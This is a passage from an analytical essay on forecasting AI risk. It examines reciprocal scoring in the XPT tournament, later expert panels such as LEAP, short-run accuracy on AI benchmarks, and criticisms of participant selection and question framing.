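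One crux was whether forecasters' peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Both groups said they would learn a lot from this. The researchers think the most likely reason is that people would take a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of surprising new information.

### Later panels

Other surveys have since asked people to predict one another's views, and some groups have guessed too low while others have guessed too high. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts how likely it was that computers capable of subjective experience would exist by 2040, and what the median answer in their own field would be. The AI researchers and policy experts guessed 32% on average, but their actual median was 50%. The seven professional forecasters guessed about 30%, but their actual median was 15%.

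If the AI specialists had simply projected their own views, their average guess should have been closer to 50%. Caviola and Saad suggest that the specialists may have thought they had special insight, or that people may keep such beliefs quiet for professional reasons, making the beliefs seem rarer than they are. The survey may also have attracted people with unusually short timelines.

In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put similar questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Both groups tended to think other people would give earlier dates than those people actually gave. But each group predicted its own members' answers accurately when asked for the year by which AI would reach a given probability of having subjective experience.

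The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert predicted in 2025 that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been "rapid". The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected it after readers objected. A panellist might answer 25% because she is certain that a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", or because she thinks there is a one-in-four chance that everyone will.

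LEAP has also asked a question about AGI whose answer depends on its own panellists' opinions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date for it was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047, so on this question the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts.

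The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) surveyed the panel in May and June. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Both figures are below the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave in 2022, but the panel's experts come from a wider range of fields, so the difference doesn't show that anyone has become less worried.

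## Does skill at predicting others show who is right?

The XPT participants who predicted other forecasters best tended to give lower estimates of AI risk. If they are also better at judging the risk itself, that is a reason to trust their lower estimates. Hadshar considers it plausible that the two skills are correlated, but says there is too little evidence to establish a link between predicting other forecasters well and long-range accuracy.

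Skill at predicting others might be evidence of who is right, because predicting a group you disagree with requires knowing its arguments and how persuasive its members find them. A sceptic who can predict the AI experts' median has probably thought about why they are worried, so her disagreement is more informative than that of someone who has never heard their case. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said understanding what other groups think is itself a kind of accuracy.

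### Evidence from short-run questions

*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out that scoring people against events adds noise, because events are partly a matter of luck. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 70% while another says 90%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.01 (lower is better), so the worse forecaster gets the better score 70% of the time. The better forecaster has the better expected score, 0.21 against 0.25, but it can take around 100 questions to tell skill from luck reliably. If we compare both forecasters with a crowd median of 72%, the first is two points away and the second is 18, and we don't have to wait for the event.

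Skill at predicting other forecasters is a sign of accuracy only if the crowd is roughly right. On short-run questions it often is, because individual errors tend to cancel out. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that researchers can identify talented forecasters before the events resolve by how similar their forecasts are to their peers'. The psychologist Mark Himmelstein and colleagues also found that people who predict the crowd's forecast well tend to make more accurate forecasts themselves. The 2021 experiments by Karger's team suggested the same.

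Agreeing with a crowd is different from predicting its forecasts, since people with unusual views may know that others don't share them. The XPT measured prediction, so studies of agreement support its method only indirectly.

Himmelstein also led work on a test of forecasting ability. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* describes a one-hour version, which combines forecasts of real events with reasoning tasks, such as revising a probability after seeing new evidence. Scores explain 75% of the variance in people's accuracy across a wide variety of events (a correlation of about 0.87). The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters, and two-thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile. In an earlier version, the reasoning tasks alone explained about 40% of the variance.

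These results suggest that forecasting ability is a real trait that researchers can measure without a months-long tournament, which makes it more believable that a short task could identify good forecasters. But the results don't show that the XPT's task did so, because they concern events that resolve soon, and skill at reasoning is not the same as skill at predicting other people.

The method's usefulness also depends on whom people are predicting. Karger told Rodriguez that if he asked her to guess what a random person in New York thought about a complex topic, her best answer might be 50%, whatever she knew about the topic. He thinks the method makes more sense when the target is a group of accurate forecasters or experts. It is reasonable to assume that such a group is accurate about next year's elections, but its accuracy about AI in 2100 is in dispute.

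### Familiarity and projection

Superforecasters had higher reciprocal scores than experts in the XPT and were less worried about existential risk. But Hadshar reports that they scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting experts.

Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another. Karger recruited some of them through a forum where they decide what to work on next. Superforecasters could know one another's habits well, such as how low a probability they tend to give unlikely events, without knowing more than anyone else about AI.

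The experts could have had the same advantage in predicting other experts, but they did no better at it than the superforecasters. Either the experts did not know one another's views especially well, or the superforecasters were skilled enough to make up for being outsiders. The first explanation seems more likely to me because the experts came from several fields, but the scores are compatible with both.

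Projection, unlike familiarity, could explain why the better predictors within each group were also less worried. For example, five people might estimate a risk at 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 1% and 20%. They know nothing about one another's views, so each predicts that the group's median will match their own estimate. The actual median is 0.4%, so the most worried person makes the worst prediction.

| Own estimate, also used as the prediction | Error in percentage points |
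|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 0.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.4% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 19.6 |

The most worried person gets the worst score, and would even if the true risk were 20%, because the calculation doesn't use the true risk. The three least worried people get the three best scores, although nobody in the group has shown any skill.

This happens partly because probabilities can't go below zero. Someone less worried than the median can miss it by at most 0.4 percentage points, while someone more worried can miss it by almost 100. Measuring errors as ratios would reduce this advantage, but the person at 20% would still come last, with a prediction 50 times too high. In a group where four people said about 20% and one said 0.4%, the sceptic would come last instead. When people project their own views onto others, a reciprocal score mostly measures how typical those views are.

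Real participants knew more about one another than these five did. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated others' forecasts. This suggests that projection affected the scores, but not that it explains the whole pattern. If everyone had only projected, the best scorers should have had views close to the medians they were predicting, or between them. On AI extinction, though, the best-scoring fifth of each group had a median forecast below the medians of both full groups.

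Skill might explain the rest, but chance might too, especially among the five best-scoring experts. Even if scores were unrelated to views, the median of five randomly chosen experts would fall within the least worried quarter of the group about one time in ten. A better test would rank people by how well they predict others on subjects unrelated to catastrophe, where worried people have no unusual views to project onto others, and then compare their estimates of AI risk.

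### The first questions to resolve

The Forecasting Research Institute found little difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and domain experts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

Both groups did much better than the educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was no sign that this beat extending the trend.

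Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
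| MMLU (questions across many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so the results favour the experts on how fast AI was improving. Multiplying those ratios would favour them by about 65 to 1 if the results were independent, but the evidence is much weaker than that because a general improvement in AI would raise all four scores.

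But the domain experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, which made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. These were different experts from the ones who forecast AI, but the results raise the possibility that specialists tend to expect too much of their own field, and that AI happened to be a field where high expectations improved accuracy.

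Faster progress also doesn't establish how likely AI is to cause extinction. When both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was still a sixth of the AI experts'. A typical superforecaster who took the benchmark results as proof that AGI was coming would therefore be much less worried than a typical expert. That forecaster might change their mind further if they inferred from the results that AGI would arrive well before 2070, or that someone who had misjudged AI's progress might have misjudged its dangers too. Both inferences are reasonable, but the benchmarks don't measure how well people will control advanced AI.

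Karger had expected a muddled result. He found that the third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had very similar median short-run forecasts. He told Rodriguez that it was "completely wishful thinking" to expect two years of results to show who was right. He said that economists still disagree about how much the internet contributed to growth over the past 30 years, even though they have the data.

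The institute then checked whether participants who had been more accurate in the short run were more or less worried about the long run. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of the risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

That makes it harder to interpret the pattern in the reciprocal scores as a sign of general forecasting ability. If good predictors of other people were less worried because they were better forecasters, the most accurate forecasters of events should have tended to be less worried too. This argument isn't conclusive, because 38 questions measure ability only roughly and a weak relationship might not show up. The institute's summary doesn't report whether participants with high reciprocal scores were also more accurate on the resolved questions, which would be a more direct test.

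One question that resolves in 2030 may separate the groups more clearly. The superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, and the domain experts gave 9%.

### Who the forecasters were

Reciprocal scores depend on the people being predicted, so doubts about the XPT's participants also apply to its scores. The most common criticism concerns the experts, who came disproportionately from the effective altruism community. Someone who knew that community well could have predicted the experts' median without knowing much about AI.

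Karger accepts that this was a convenience sample. About 500 people applied, and the organisers chose those who seemed to have the most expertise. He would have preferred to start with a defined population, as AI Impacts does when it surveys people who have published computer science papers, although who chooses to reply can bias those surveys too.

He also argues that selection could have worked in either direction. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend months forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, so the superforecasters who did join may have been more worried than those who stayed away. He is less concerned about selection among the experts because their estimates were similar to those in earlier surveys. That is only mildly reassuring, since earlier surveys may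 have attracted the same kinds of people.

So many experts left the tournament early that Karger thinks it is hard to measure how much people changed their minds. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% in the first stage to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, but he doesn't put much weight on this apparent convergence. He is less worried about the final estimates, because the people who stayed mostly kept their original views. Still, their answers can't show what the people who left would have said after four months. The institute has since switched to shorter surveys for its work on nuclear risk.

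Some participants were scathing about the effort others made. One said that people had given an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically impossible, and that someone had estimated that fewer than 100 humans would ever live in the future. Another thought the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster.

Karger read the discussions as they happened, and said that some were excellent while others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He replies that critics can always say people should have tried harder, and that participants engaged more in the XPT than in earlier studies of these risks. Using medians also keeps a few absurd answers from distorting the results, but it helps less if many people were careless. A participant who noticed the carelessness would have scored best by predicting the careless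 answers.

### How the organisers asked the questions

The materials for the AI questions included earlier estimates of the risk, several of them 5%. One participant, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had treated the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% as the extreme view and hadn't wanted to go above it. Such anchoring could have lowered worried participants' forecasts and raised sceptics', though the superforecasters' final median was far below most of the published figures. The published estimates could also have helped participants predict one another's forecasts, since everyone had seen the same numbers.

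The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, had two reviewers evaluate the tournament's first report (*Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2024; *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, an unverified comparison that the AI model Claude wrote, their concerns included anchoring, the choice of experts, dropout and the statistics. One statistical complaint was that the confidence intervals did not capture uncertainty properly. The intervals show how much a group's median might change with different members, but not how unsure each member is. If 100 people all said 1% but thought they might be wrong by a factor of ten, the interval would still be very narrow.

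According to the same comparison, the version published in 2025 kept this approach and added no formal analysis of dropout, but it did add a discussion of whether anonymity throughout the tournament would have made it easier for people to change their minds. Claude found no written response from the researchers to the evaluations.

The most troubling evidence about the format comes from the institute's survey of the public. Several hundred people gave a median of 2% for human extinction from AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause, close to the range of the tournament's estimates. The researchers then asked the same people for odds instead, and showed them the known probabilities of eight to ten unlikely events. The medians fell to one in 30 million for AI and one in 15 million for any cause.

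The examples may have affected people's answers as much as the odds did. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the least likely examples and found that several people had just been choosing the lowest number available. Karger said these people might be badly calibrated, or might only have meant that the risk was very low. If they meant the latter, neither 2% nor one in 30 million is a considered estimate.

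Reference points can also help. When Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. He said the right answer was about one in 50,000. This example involves only one person and one question, and unlike extinction from AI, deaths from stings have a known rate. Karger's colleagues are running a larger experiment on how to ask about unlikely events.

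The institute had not repeated the test with superforecasters or experts when Karger gave the interview, so nobody knew how far a different format would have moved their estimates. Reciprocal scoring can't reveal an error caused by the format, because if the format pushes everyone's answers up by a factor of ten, people who predict those answers correctly will still get excellent scores. Karger also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' estimates, because both could be too high or too low.
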